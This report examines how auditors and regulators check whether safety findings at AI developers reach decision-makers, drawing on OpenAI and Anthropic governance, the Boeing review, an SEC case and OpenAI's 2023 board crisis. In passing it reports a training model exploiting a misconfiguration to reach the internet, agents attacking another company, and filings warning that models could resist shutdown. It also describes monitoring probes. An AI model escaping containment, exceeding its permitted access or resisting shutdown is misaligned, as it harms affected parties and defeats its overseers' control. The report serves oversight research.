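# How external auditors and regulators assess internal safety-risk communication at AI developers

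## Risk information inside an AI developer, and how an outsider can test its flow

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They test their models for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks, and monitor how the models behave in training and in use. The company that built an unreleased model therefore has most of the available knowledge about its dangers. Risk information is any finding, warning or estimate about harm that a developer's models or practices could cause. Escalation means passing that information to someone with the authority to act on it.

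Outsiders want to know whether escalation works, meaning whether an alarming test result reaches the people who decide on training, release and disclosure, intact and in time. An external assessor is any outside person or body that examines a developer, whether the company hired it, invited it or was required to accept it. Some assessors carry out audits, in which they check a claim or practice against a stated standard and report a conclusion. Until recently, assessors mostly examined things other than escalation. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) found many outside checks on narrow technical claims, such as a model's hacking ability or a data-security certificate, but little evidence of outside checks on how developers govern themselves.

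### Who finds out, and who decides

Several groups inside a developer produce risk information. Evaluation teams test a model for dangerous capabilities. Alignment teams study whether it pursues aims that nobody gave it. Security teams investigate intrusions and protect the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) from theft. Monitoring teams watch what models and customers do. Here, "safety team" refers to all of these groups, as distinct from the product team, which builds and ships products, and leadership, the executives and directors who make decisions.

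OpenAI (2025), in an update on its voluntary commitments, described platform safety teams that monitor deployed models and pass what they learn to the teams that work on earlier stages. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI also monitors all its frontier reinforcement learning runs (training by trial and reward) with probes that look for patterns in a model's internal activity, reviewer models that examine its reasoning, and software agents that can read a whole transcript and decide whether a human should step in. In September 2026, a model in training exploited a network misconfiguration and reached the live internet. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a human responder began to review the alert three minutes later. These are OpenAI's own figures, and they don't include how long the news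 took to reach leadership.

The person who finds a danger usually cannot hold back a release, so developers designate groups that should receive such findings. At OpenAI, the first is the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of leaders from different parts of the company. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rulebook for severe risks, the group recommends what safeguards a model needs, leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. When OpenAI issued the current version in April 2025, Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported that Sandhini Agarwal chaired the advisory group, that the chair's term was one year, and that the framework did not name the group's members. The board formed its committee in May 2024. According to the same article, Carnegie Mellon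 professor Zico Kolter has chaired it since that September, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, no longer sits on it.

In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was redrafting the framework after its own agents had attacked another company. Release is also no longer the only point at which safety is reviewed. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before it goes to customers. These reviews create more points at which findings can be reported and assessors can look for them.

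However, OpenAI wrote in the November post that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the board committee. The word "may" should concern an assessor, because an optional review can't be enforced as a rule. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document written to meet Californian and European law, is firmer in places. It commits OpenAI to documenting why it considers a model's risks acceptable, and it lists employee escalation among the channels through which the company may learn of an incident. But the advisory group's recommendations still inform the justification only "as available and appropriate".

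Someone also has to combine findings from different teams. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework assigned this to a Preparedness team, which was to collate the other teams' input and report regularly to the advisory group. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team. In an update to *OpenAI preparedness team*, Constantin (2026) recorded that OpenAI denied this and said it has research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all of whom report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. In both accounts, the work is divided by subject. For an assessor, whether the team was disbanded matters less than who now compiles the advisory group's reports, because a finding that spans two subjects may be missed if each leader leaves it to the other.

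Anthropic's counterpart is the Responsible Scaling Officer, named after the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rulebook for catastrophic risk. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* traces the commitment to appoint one to the policy's first version, from 2023. In the spring 2025 version, Anthropic promised to keep the post and to set up a process for staff to raise concerns anonymously. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026. The introduction to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective July 8, describes the governance commitments as similar to the previous ones, which suggests that the post survived. The rewrite added risk reports, in which Anthropic argues how much risk its models pose and why it accepts that risk. It publishes them with sensitive passages redacted.

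### Four things that can go wrong

Suppose an evaluator sees a danger while testing a model, leadership releases the model, and the danger then causes harm. This could have happened in at least four ways.

The evaluator may not have recorded the finding, perhaps because they took it for a bug in the test and only mentioned it to a colleague. Or the finding may be stranded in a log or ticket because nobody passed it to a person who could act on it. It may also have been softened between the evaluator's notes and the committee's papers, so that "the model succeeded in a quarter of attempts" became "some capability observed, further testing planned". Softening is the hardest of these to prove, because every summary leaves things out and the people who wrote it usually had a defensible reason for their wording.

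In the last history, leadership received the full finding and overruled it. That decision may have been terrible, and a court or regulator may say so, but the communication worked. OpenAI's framework expressly allows leadership to reject the advisory group's recommendations, so rejecting one is consistent with the company's procedure. Assessors who count every bad outcome as a communication failure will recommend better reporting lines to a company whose problem is its appetite for risk. They can just as easily mistake a communication failure for a decision. After an accident, executives may prefer to say that nobody told them or, if ignorance looks worse, that they knew about the risk and weighed it. A dated record of the information they received is the best check on either account.

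Whether a finding is stranded or overruled depends on whether the person who dismissed it had the company's authority to accept the risk. If a middle manager without that authority reads the ticket and judges it too minor to pass on, the finding is stranded from the committee's point of view.

### What an assessor can look at

Gomez and colleagues sort the evidence into four kinds, using a scheme from earlier work on outside reviews of developers' safety frameworks. Structural evidence describes how the company intends to govern itself, and includes organization charts, policies and board minutes. Procedural evidence covers working instructions, such as those for running an evaluation or responding to an incident. Operational evidence shows what people did, and comes from interviews, walkthroughs (in which an employee takes the assessor through a process step by step), incident records and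 internal messages. Technical evidence includes evaluation results, system logs, code and model weights.

Auditors distinguish between the design of a control and its operation, which require different evidence. The design is adequate if the procedure would work when people follow it, and the operation is adequate if people did follow it. For example, a developer might require every high-severity test result to go to the safety committee within five days. An assessor can judge the design of that rule from documents, but judging its operation means checking whether, say, the last thirty such results reached the committee on time. Gomez and colleagues argue that without operational evidence an audit can assess only the design. Their cautionary example is Equifax, the American credit bureau that lost the data of many millions of people in 2017, which had risk registers and incident policies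 but had left known vulnerabilities unpatched.

The paper proposes a department inside the company that would report to the board and expect unrestricted access. It does not report on any audits carried out at an AI developer. Its sorting also applies to outsiders, but they get only the access that the company or the law gives them, and less access supports only a weaker grade of assurance. Several of the paper's suggested tests bear directly on escalation. An auditor with unredacted board and committee minutes can look for deployments that went ahead despite documented and unresolved safety concerns. The auditor can also look for times when the safety framework stopped or changed a decision. If the framework has changed nothing in two years, it may be that no dangers arose, or that information about them did not reach the people making decisions.

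Their scheme needs one adjustment for this purpose, because it rates technical evidence as less critical for audits of governance than for audits of models and systems. That rating is reasonable if the question is who holds which powers. But a dangerous finding usually first appears in an evaluation log, and an assessor who never sees the logs has to take the company's word for what there was to escalate. The assessor could start with an index of the test runs, including their dates and main results, and would not need the model weights or full transcripts.

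Readers of an assessment also need to know what the assessor saw, and they often cannot tell. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports on frontier models for how fully they disclosed their context, on a scale from 0 to 2. The average was 0.35 for access and resources, and 0.15 for integrity, which covers how the auditors were chosen and who paid them. The scores show that the field has habitually disclosed little of this context, but they do not measure audits of communication, since all the reports concern models and many came from the developers.

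### Forward and backward through the record

Financial auditors test records in two directions. Tracing follows a source document, such as a warehouse delivery note, forward into the accounts to find missing entries. Vouching follows an entry in the accounts back to its source document to find unsupported entries. For risk information, tracing follows a finding forward to the decision it should have informed, and vouching follows a statement, such as "testing showed no dangerous capability", back to its evidence.

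An example shows why an assessor needs both. The company and everything in the table are fictional. The company's policy requires the safety committee to see, before release, the result of any test in which a model breaks into a secured practice network in more than 2 of 20 attempts.

| Date | Record | Content |
|---|---|---|
| March 3 | Evaluation log | The model breaks in on 5 of 20 attempts |
| March 4 | Ticket | An evaluator links the test run and marks it high severity |
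| March 9 | Memo to the committee | The head of evaluation reports 5 of 20 and recommends a delay |
| March 12 | Committee minutes | "No cyber result above threshold"; the only paper listed is a results table dated March 2 |
| March 16 | Release decision | The chief executive approves release and cites the minutes |

An assessor who vouches starts from the release decision and works back through the records, finding support for every statement. The decision is based on the minutes, the minutes on the table of March 2, and the table on real results from real test runs. The only sign of a problem is the table's date, one day before the dangerous run, which a careful reader might notice. An assessor who traces starts from the log and can follow the finding to the ticket and then to the memo, but finds no record of it after that, because it dropped out between March 9 and March 12.

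The assessor cannot yet tell from the gap which failure occurred. If the committee's secretary never opened the memo, the finding was stranded. If someone mentioned it at the meeting as "a cyber result we're still checking", it arrived softened. Or the committee may have discussed the full memo, decided that the practice network was unrealistic, and kept poor minutes, in which case the members overruled the finding and the fault lies in the record. To determine which of these happened, the assessor needs mail delivery records, earlier drafts of the minutes, and interviews with the people who were in the room, preferably one at a time. In any case, the design of the control was sound, since the policy required the right thing, but its operation failed, or at best nobody can show that it worked.

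All this depends on an audit trail, meaning time-stamped records from which an outsider can reconstruct who knew, said and decided what, and when. Routine deletion can destroy these records. Gomez and colleagues describe a hypothetical audit finding in which a company purged key incident data under its ordinary retention rules before anyone investigated. They suggest keeping flagged sessions for, as an example, 90 days. That may be enough for engineers investigating a recent failure, but it is too short for testing escalation when audits happen once a year, which Gomez and colleagues treat as the professional baseline for high-risk areas. Under a 90-day rule, the log of March 3 would be gone by early June.

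### How much a clean sample proves

A developer may produce hundreds of findings a year, and few assessors can trace them all. They can draw a random sample. Suppose that a share p of the findings on a list gets lost on the way to the people who decide. One finding picked at random then has a chance of 1 − p of having arrived, and n of them have a chance of (1 − p)^n of all having arrived, as long as the list is much longer than the sample. The assessor traces n findings, sees that every one arrived, and asks how large p could be before such a clean result would be a fluke of less than 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the upper bound at 95% confidence:

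p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 25 the bound is about 11%, so a company that loses one warning in ten could still have all 25 findings arrive. For n = 59 the bound is about 5%. Dividing 3 by n gives nearly the same answers. To lower the bound to 1%, the assessor would need 299 findings, all of which arrived. The bound is an upper limit, not an estimate, and the true loss rate may well be zero.

If only 24 of the 25 findings arrived, the upper bound rises to about 18%. The bound is lower when the total number of findings is small. If the company had only 40 findings and the assessor traced 25 of them without a loss, then at the same confidence no more than 2 of the 40, or 5%, went missing.

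Random sampling also treats all findings alike, which is a poor fit when some are much more serious than others. If 3 findings out of 300 are grave, a random sample of 25 will miss all three about 77% of the time. The assessor should therefore trace every grave finding and sample the rest. Because the team under examination usually assigns the severity labels, the assessor should check some of those too.

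The larger difficulty is that the arithmetic covers only findings on the list. Suppose a company had 130 findings, of which 100 were entered in its tracker and reached the committee, while the other 30 were never entered and never reached anyone. An assessor working from the tracker could trace all 100 and report a perfect record, even though the company lost 23% of its findings. A larger sample would not help, because findings that are not on the list cannot be selected. Findings missing from the tracker also tend to be the ones that went unreported, since an evaluator who was too busy to open a ticket was probably too busy to write the memo. Asking people to list their findings can miss the same ones, even if nobody is hiding anything, because people will remember the findings they followed up.

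So the list should come from a source that the audited team does not curate. Published cases are the worst source. For example, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced in September 2026 that further testing had led the company to designate Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. The public hears about test results like this one because they led to a formal decision.

Records generated automatically during the work are more promising. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes OpenAI's Control Room, a central service that can halt research jobs. Each job gets a unique ID, every job in which a model acts as an agent must be linked to an approved safety case, and the service blocks any job from generating output without authorization. If it works as OpenAI says, researchers cannot run such a job without leaving an entry. An assessor could pick job IDs at random and ask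 what each run found and who was told. However, OpenAI built the system to stop runaway models, not to help auditors, and it records jobs rather than findings. Since most jobs will be uneventful, the assessor would do better to sample heavily from those that the service terminated or that triggered a monitoring alert. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out a broader plan to collect and centralize logs of all critical AI development activity and use AI to search them for problems, including worrying behavior by insiders. In both cases the company would still own the records, and an assessor would want to know who can edit them.

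Some safety concerns are voiced but never recorded in a developer's risk register, so an assessor has to ask people about them. A useful check is to ask twenty employees each to recall a worrying result from the past year, then see how many of those results appear in the register. If four are missing, the register is incomplete, whatever a sample of its entries showed. The check depends on which employees are asked, and companies like to make that choice themselves. In November 2026, OpenAI admitted embedded evaluators, who are external assessors working inside a developer for weeks or months. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), researchers complained that none of the evaluators could read the staff's internal messages and that the company had to approve their contacts in advance, though OpenAI said that they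 could ask for others.

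## Two precedents: the Boeing safety culture review and the First American disclosure case

Assessors in older industries have also depended on companies for access to staff, even when the law required the assessment. An expert panel ordered by Congress spent a year reviewing safety at the aircraft maker Boeing. It interviewed people at every level but did not trace what happened to any single warning. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what listed companies tell investors, brought a much narrower case against First American Financial, a title insurer, based on one security report that did not reach executives in time.

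### Who examined Boeing, and how

After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in 2020. Section 103 called for an expert panel to review how makers of large airliners manage safety. The panel first met in March 2023 and published its findings in February 2024 in *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, a report from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator. An organization designation authorization lets a company's own employees do some of the FAA's work, such as approving designs and inspecting production. Boeing paid the more than 1,000 employees who did this work, but they had to act independently of the company when acting for the FAA.

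Congress asked the panel three main questions. The first was whether Boeing's safety management fostered the kind of safety culture that the International Civil Aviation Organization describes in its *Safety Management Manual*. The second was whether Boeing had instilled a commitment to safety above all other priorities in the staff who supported the delegated work. The third was whether Boeing, given its structure and culture, could make sound decisions in that work. The Act did not direct the panel to investigate any particular accident.

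Congress also fixed the panel's composition. Of the 24 members, five were FAA employees, two came from NASA, and six represented unions, including those of Boeing's machinists and engineers. Four worked for airlines and four for other companies with delegated powers. The rest were two independent engineering experts and a lawyer, who could not have worked for Boeing in the previous ten years.

The panel received more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and analyzed seven surveys that Boeing and the two unions had conducted. Over eleven weeks it held more than 250 interviews of at least an hour each. The Boeing interviewees worked at six company locations and ranged from line workers to senior executives and a director. The total also includes interviews with FAA staff, and the panel did not say how many were with people from Boeing.

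Boeing had some influence over this evidence. All document requests went through two company contacts, and Boeing handled interview logistics. Some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand. The panel did not explain who chose the interviewees, an important omission when assessing whether staff feel free to speak. Panel members had also signed non-disclosure agreements, which kept proprietary information out of the report and prevented them from using assistants to review the documents.

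### What managers said and what staff said

The panel identified leadership's position from Boeing's policies, presentations, executive interviews, and the board's 2023 statement to shareholders. It then looked for the same commitments in the surveys and in interviews with lower-level employees. Members sorted survey responses as positive or negative on each question Congress had asked. They wrote their criteria for the interviews only after the interviews were over, which is a weakness because interviewers who have already formed an impression can write criteria that fit it.

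The panel reported a "disconnect" between senior management and the rest of the organization on safety culture. Many employees did not know about the company-wide safety culture program or its purpose, and most understood its main concepts poorly. The panel published no counts by rank, so readers cannot tell how wide the gap was. Some of this evidence also concerns whether employees knew the program's vocabulary. A mechanic who can't define "Just Culture", the program's term for treating people fairly when they report mistakes, may still report a cracked part, and the panel acknowledged that some employees could point to daily activities that fit the concepts.

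The panel used executive pay to check Boeing's commitment to safety without relying on the words people used to describe it. Boeing's board had told shareholders that safety was paramount, but the panel calculated that the product safety measure made up about 4% of the 2022 annual incentive award.

The panel's findings on reporting channels are more relevant to escalation. Boeing launched Speak Up, an online portal for confidential reports, in 2019. Employees doubted that it protected their anonymity, were unsure which of several reporting systems to use, and preferred to tell their managers. Many concerns may have reached the right person this way, but the panel could not verify that managers recorded and resolved them systematically. The Speak Up database was therefore an incomplete record of the concerns staff had raised. Employees who filed reports did not consistently learn the outcome,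 which gave them little reason to file another.

Staff also feared retaliation, and the panel identified arrangements that made the fear reasonable. A manager who set an employee's pay and promotion might also have to investigate a safety report from the same reporting line. Boeing had reorganized the employees who acted for the FAA to protect them from pressure. The panel judged the new structure better, but the company could still punish these employees through salary decisions and furlough rankings. Some said they had been reassigned without asking to be, or that their leaders had begun to behave differently. These accounts show that retaliation was possible and that people worried about it, but the panel did not investigate them individually and could not say how often retaliation occurred. The panel asked Boeing for measurements of whether the protections worked. Boeing supplied none,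 and panel members concluded that the company was not actively monitoring the protections.

In 2020 the FAA accepted Boeing's safety management system as meeting the relevant standards. The review panel agreed that the written procedures reflected those standards, but found that many employees did not understand their role in them. Some engineers had new supervisors on the organization chart but in practice still reported to their old ones.

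The FAA also had escalation problems. FAA employees told the panel of cases in which FAA managers had overruled the staff overseeing Boeing by reaching agreements with the company without consulting those staff.

The panel made 53 recommendations and gave Boeing six months to produce an action plan. In its response, *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (September 2024), the FAA agreed with all 53, of which 44 were for Boeing, seven for the FAA and two for both, and said it was tracking the completion of each one. Boeing can complete a recommendation to explain Speak Up's anonymity better without making anyone trust it. To find out whether trust has improved, someone has to ask the staff again, and the panel recommended regular surveys, with the results going to leadership.

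### First American and the report of January 2019

First American handled documents for property sales and shared images of them through an application called EaglePro. A design defect in the application dated from 2014, according to Faruqi & Faruqi's *SEC Settles Charges against First American Financial Corporation over Cybersecurity Vulnerability* (2021). In January 2019 the company's security staff identified the vulnerability in a report but did not fix it, even though company policy required them to.

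On May 24, 2019, a journalist told First American about the flaw, which had exposed more than 800 million document images, according to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *SEC Settles Charges Against Real Estate Services Company Over Control Failures*. The company then made public statements about it. FX News Group's *SEC charges First American with cybersecurity disclosure controls failures* reports that the senior executives responsible for those statements did not know that staff had found the flaw months earlier and left it unfixed, in breach of policy. The executives therefore assessed the risk and decided what to say about it without this information.

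The SEC issued its order on June 14, 2021, according to NYU's *First American Financial Corporation*, an entry in a database of enforcement cases. The SEC charged the company with breaching Rule 13a-15(a) under the Securities Exchange Act, which requires companies to maintain disclosure controls. These are procedures designed to ensure that a company records, processes, summarizes and reports required information on time, and that staff collect this information and pass it to senior management, who decide what to disclose. Sullivan & Cromwell's *SEC Charges Issuer for Inadequate Cybersecurity Disclosure Controls* reports that First American agreed to stop any violations and pay $487,616, without admitting or denying the findings.

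The SEC did not need to prove that anyone had meant to conceal the January report. A charge of securities fraud generally requires proof that the accused intended to deceive or acted recklessly, and executives who did not know about the report would have had a good defense. Under the controls rule, their ignorance counted against the company, because the violation was failing to maintain procedures that would have brought the report to them. The D&O Diary's *Title Insurance Company Settles SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Related Charges* (2021) quotes the SEC's finding that on the day the journalist called, First American "did not have any disclosure controls and procedures related to cybersecurity".

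The January finding did not reach the executives, and the rule addresses that failure. If they had read the report, made the required disclosures and still left the flaw open, they would not have broken this rule.

The First American case has limits as a precedent. The company settled, so no court tested the SEC's reasoning. The rule also concerns procedures designed to bring information to management, which makes it harder to use against a company that has a sensible procedure but sometimes fails to follow it. In *SEC v. SolarWinds* (2024), a federal judge in New York dismissed a disclosure-controls charge against a software company that had a system for escalating security incidents but had misclassified two of them. The SEC knew which warning to trace at First American because a journalist had already exposed the flaw. The SEC did not estimate in its order how many other security reports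 had failed to reach the executives.

### Disclosure controls at a listed AI developer

The rule covers every company with securities registered under Section 12 of the Exchange Act, and a company must register its shares under that section to list them on an American exchange. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26, 2026, and its shares began trading on November 19, according to WBUR's *Anthropic begins trading on the Nasdaq* (2026), so the rule now applies to it. The rule also applies to SpaceX, which develops the Grok models and listed in June, and to Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind and has long been listed. It generally doesn't cover developers that stay private.

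A registration statement does not have to include management's conclusion on whether the company's disclosure controls are effective. The chief executive and chief financial officer must state that conclusion in the regular reports the company files after listing. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Disclosure Controls and Procedures Not Just a Quarterly Certification* used the First American case to warn companies against treating the evaluation as a formality. Anthropic's first conclusion will probably appear in its annual report for 2026, because an amended registration statement already covered the third quarter.

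The filing indicates what kinds of information those controls may have to convey. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* counts 93 pages of risk factors out of 335. Anthropic warned investors that its models might advance faster than it could evaluate and safeguard them. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company also warned that models could resist shutdown or gain access to other companies' systems. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* notes that Anthropic said it regularly makes judgment calls about whether a model is safe enough to release. After a company tells investors that something could happen, an internal finding that it has happened may affect what the next filing must say. If an evaluator at Anthropic made such a finding and the people preparing the filing never heard of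 it, the SEC could ask Anthropic the questions it asked First American.

However, it could ask them only about information that the company must disclose to investors. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, argued that AI needs a second kind of prospectus because the existing one leaves out most of the risks to everyone else. A test result could matter greatly to public safety even if the company doesn't have to disclose it to shareholders. The rule also sends information to management, and nothing in it requires a safety finding to reach the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which exists partly to keep the company to its public mission. The trust elects four of the company's seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

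SEC staff also review a filing before it takes effect. The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* explains that they may ask a company to substantiate its claims or expand its account of the risks. This resembles vouching, but the staff receive no list of internal findings to trace, and the cover of the prospectus states that the SEC has not passed judgment on the document's accuracy.

The penalty would also need to be much larger to deter a company of Anthropic's size. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic needs under four minutes to take in the amount First American paid.

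### How far the comparison holds

Both American cases rested on a legal mandate, which an assessor invited by an AI developer lacks. Even with this mandate, the Boeing panel worked through company contacts and went without measurements that Boeing didn't supply. But the mandate gave the panel members Boeing did not choose and let it put the burden of proof on the company, so that missing evidence counted against Boeing. A developer could grant an invited assessor both of these by contract. The union surveys would be harder to replace, because they gave the panel a source of staff opinion that management had not produced, and most employees of AI developers have no union to run such a survey.

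The panel also had a settled standard. Boeing had adopted the same five-part model of safety culture that the panel used, which left little room to dispute the criteria. AI developers write their own safety frameworks and revise them often. Proposals that borrow from financial auditing would supply some common rules, but agreement on what counts as a dangerous result will take longer. The SEC's question, whether a report reached the executives before they spoke, depends less on such agreement. An assessor can answer it by checking dates and recipients, without deciding whether the report was right.

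The technology in both cases was also fairly stable. The EaglePro defect was in the application for about five years, and once someone had described it, nobody had to debate whether it was real. A worrying result from an AI model is easier to dispute because it may depend on how the evaluators prompted the model or how realistic the test was. The Boeing panel could spend a year on its review because the company was still making the same kinds of aircraft when it finished. Even so, Boeing revised some of its safety documents while the panel was reading them, and marked the changes to its main safety manual only as "Major Rewrite". An AI developer may release several models and rewrite its safety framework in a year, so a review at the panel's pace could describe procedures that the company no longer uses.

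## OpenAI's 2023 board crisis: a law firm's review and later sworn testimony

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and removed the company's president, Greg Brockman, from the board. Nearly all the staff signed a letter demanding Altman's return, and four days after the dismissal the company decided to rehire both men. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, left the board.

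The law firm WilmerHale reviewed these events for OpenAI's new board, which published a short summary in March 2024. Lawyers for Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now owns a competitor, later obtained documents and sworn testimony about them for a lawsuit that went to trial in 2026. The lawsuit produced evidence on whether Altman accurately described the company's safety reviews to colleagues and directors, although neither WilmerHale nor Musk's lawyers set out to assess how a developer communicates safety information internally.

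### What WilmerHale did and what OpenAI published

Two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, made up the committee that oversaw the review. They interviewed several law firms before choosing two WilmerHale lawyers, as OpenAI (2023) announced that December. According to the summary OpenAI published three months later, the firm's task was to review the events surrounding the dismissal. It also evaluated management and governance issues that people had raised with the old board, and others it found itself.

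WilmerHale reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted "dozens" of interviews with former directors, executives, the old board's advisers and other witnesses. OpenAI did not give the exact number of interviews or say how many interviewees, if any, worked on safety below executive level.

WilmerHale found that the old board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down. It concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion but had moved quickly, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond to their concerns, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The firm also found that the decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security". Taylor repeated this to reporters and called the matter "simply a breakdown in trust", according to OODAloop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024).

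That last finding concerns only the directors' motives, so it doesn't clear OpenAI's safety communication. Suppose a director learns that the chief executive has reported a safety approval that nobody gave. The director may think the product harmless and still stop trusting the chief executive. WilmerHale could then truthfully find that the dismissal was about trust and not product safety, even though the director lost trust because of a false report about a safety process. OpenAI's summary gives no examples of what made the directors lose trust, so a reader can't tell whether anything like this happened.

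OpenAI published no fuller report, and one may never have been written. The journalist Ronan Farrow said in the interview *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman's 'unconstrained' relationship with the truth* that he had confirmed WilmerHale delivered its findings only in oral briefings. OODAloop wrote in 2024 that the lawyers had submitted a report, though that report could have been oral. If Farrow is right, there is no written report that a later board could reread or a court could order OpenAI to produce.

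Employees also had no confidential way to give the investigators information, according to a Washington Post report relayed in Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. This is partly because a company normally controls the legal privilege over interviews that a law firm conducts on its behalf, so the lawyers can't promise employees that the company will never learn what they said. The committee could still have told WilmerHale to keep names from management. Without such protection, an engineer who knew that a model had skipped a safety review would have had to tell lawyers working for the board of a company that Altman was running again. OpenAI announced an anonymous whistleblower hotline on the day it announced the end of the review, too late to help the investigators.

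At least one outside lawyer, Simon Gaugush, doubted the review's purpose from the start, saying it felt "more like a showpiece" to restore the confidence of investors and staff, according to Carlton Fields' *Simon Gaugush Quoted in Bloomberg Law*. He had no access to the evidence, and a review can both reassure investors and be thorough. But OpenAI published too little for outsiders to judge how thorough this one was.

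### Evidence about the Deployment Safety Board

The Deployment Safety Board (DSB), a joint body of OpenAI and its largest investor, Microsoft, reviewed new models before release. An assessor would want to know whether releases went through the DSB and whether OpenAI's directors were told the truth about this. Evidence has emerged about three relevant episodes.

The most direct account of what the directors were told comes from journalist Keach Hagey's book, which is based on interviews with insiders. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarizes the book as saying that Altman told the board in the winter of 2022 that the DSB had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, and that Toner later learned it had approved only one. In May 2024 Toner said on a podcast that Altman had more than once given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes.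 Fortune (2024) reported that she and McCauley also argued in The Economist that month that no AI company could be trusted to regulate itself. None of these statements was made under oath.

In another episode, Microsoft reportedly deployed GPT-4 in India before the DSB had approved it. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* lists the deployment among the red flags that led the board to dismiss Altman. That is hard to reconcile with WilmerHale's finding on product safety, unless the directors cared less about the danger of the deployment than about how they found out.

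The best sworn evidence came from Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer in 2023. In a video deposition shown to the jury in May 2026, she said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the DSB (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*). When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no" (Futurism, *Under Oath*).

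The model was apparently GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI had announced eleven days before the dismissal. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, had made the same allegation in a 52-page memo to the independent directors, in a section titled "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". Jason was Jason Kwon, a senior executive who had served as general counsel. OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy questioned Sutskever about this section in October 2025. His answers appear in *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, a forum copy of excerpts. All the screenshots in the section had come from Murati. Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon, and he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this".

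The memo adds almost nothing to Murati's testimony because she was its source. She heard Altman's statement herself, but whether it was false depends on what the legal department had concluded, and the lawyer asked her only for the truth "as you understand it". Kwon's testimony or the department's emails would be better evidence, although OpenAI could try to withhold legal advice as privileged.

Her allegation also concerns what Altman told an executive rather than the board, but what an executive is told can affect what the board learns. If a technology chief believes that the lawyers have waived a review, she has no reason to warn the directors that a model is skipping it. A false statement can therefore prevent an escalation without leaving an unresolved ticket for an assessor to find.

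It is even less clear whether GPT-4 Turbo did skip the review. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released it without a safety review, and asked David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance, to assume this was true. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, according to Piedmont Exedra. His view of controls is sensible, but he was answering a hypothetical question, so his answer is not evidence that the model skipped the review. Musk's side was also paying him $1,500 an hour.

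McCauley testified in more general terms about resistance to oversight and said, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us." She also said the nonprofit's structure depended on leadership keeping the board informed.

OpenAI answered these allegations partly through Eddy's questions, which showed how little Sutskever had checked. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported that OpenAI also argued more broadly that Musk was using the lawsuit to undermine a competitor. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported Altman's testimony that Musk had wanted to control OpenAI and profit from it. Musk's motives matter when weighing the evidence his lawyers selected, but they don't establish whether Murati's account is accurate.

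| Question | OpenAI's summary of the review | Later evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the directors lost trust in Altman? | Yes | Yes (McCauley, sworn) | In both |
| Was the dismissal rushed? | Yes, with no full inquiry | Yes (Sutskever, sworn) | In both |
| Did Altman falsely tell Murati that the lawyers had waived a DSB review? | Not mentioned | Yes (Murati, sworn) | Asserted under oath, with no court finding |
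| Did GPT-4 Turbo skip the DSB? | Not mentioned | Musk's lawyers said so; Sutskever did not know | Unresolved |
| Did Altman report three DSB approvals when there was one? | Not mentioned | Yes (insiders, in Hagey's book) | Unresolved |
| Did product safety concerns prompt the dismissal? | No | Press account lists the India deployment as a red flag | Disputed |

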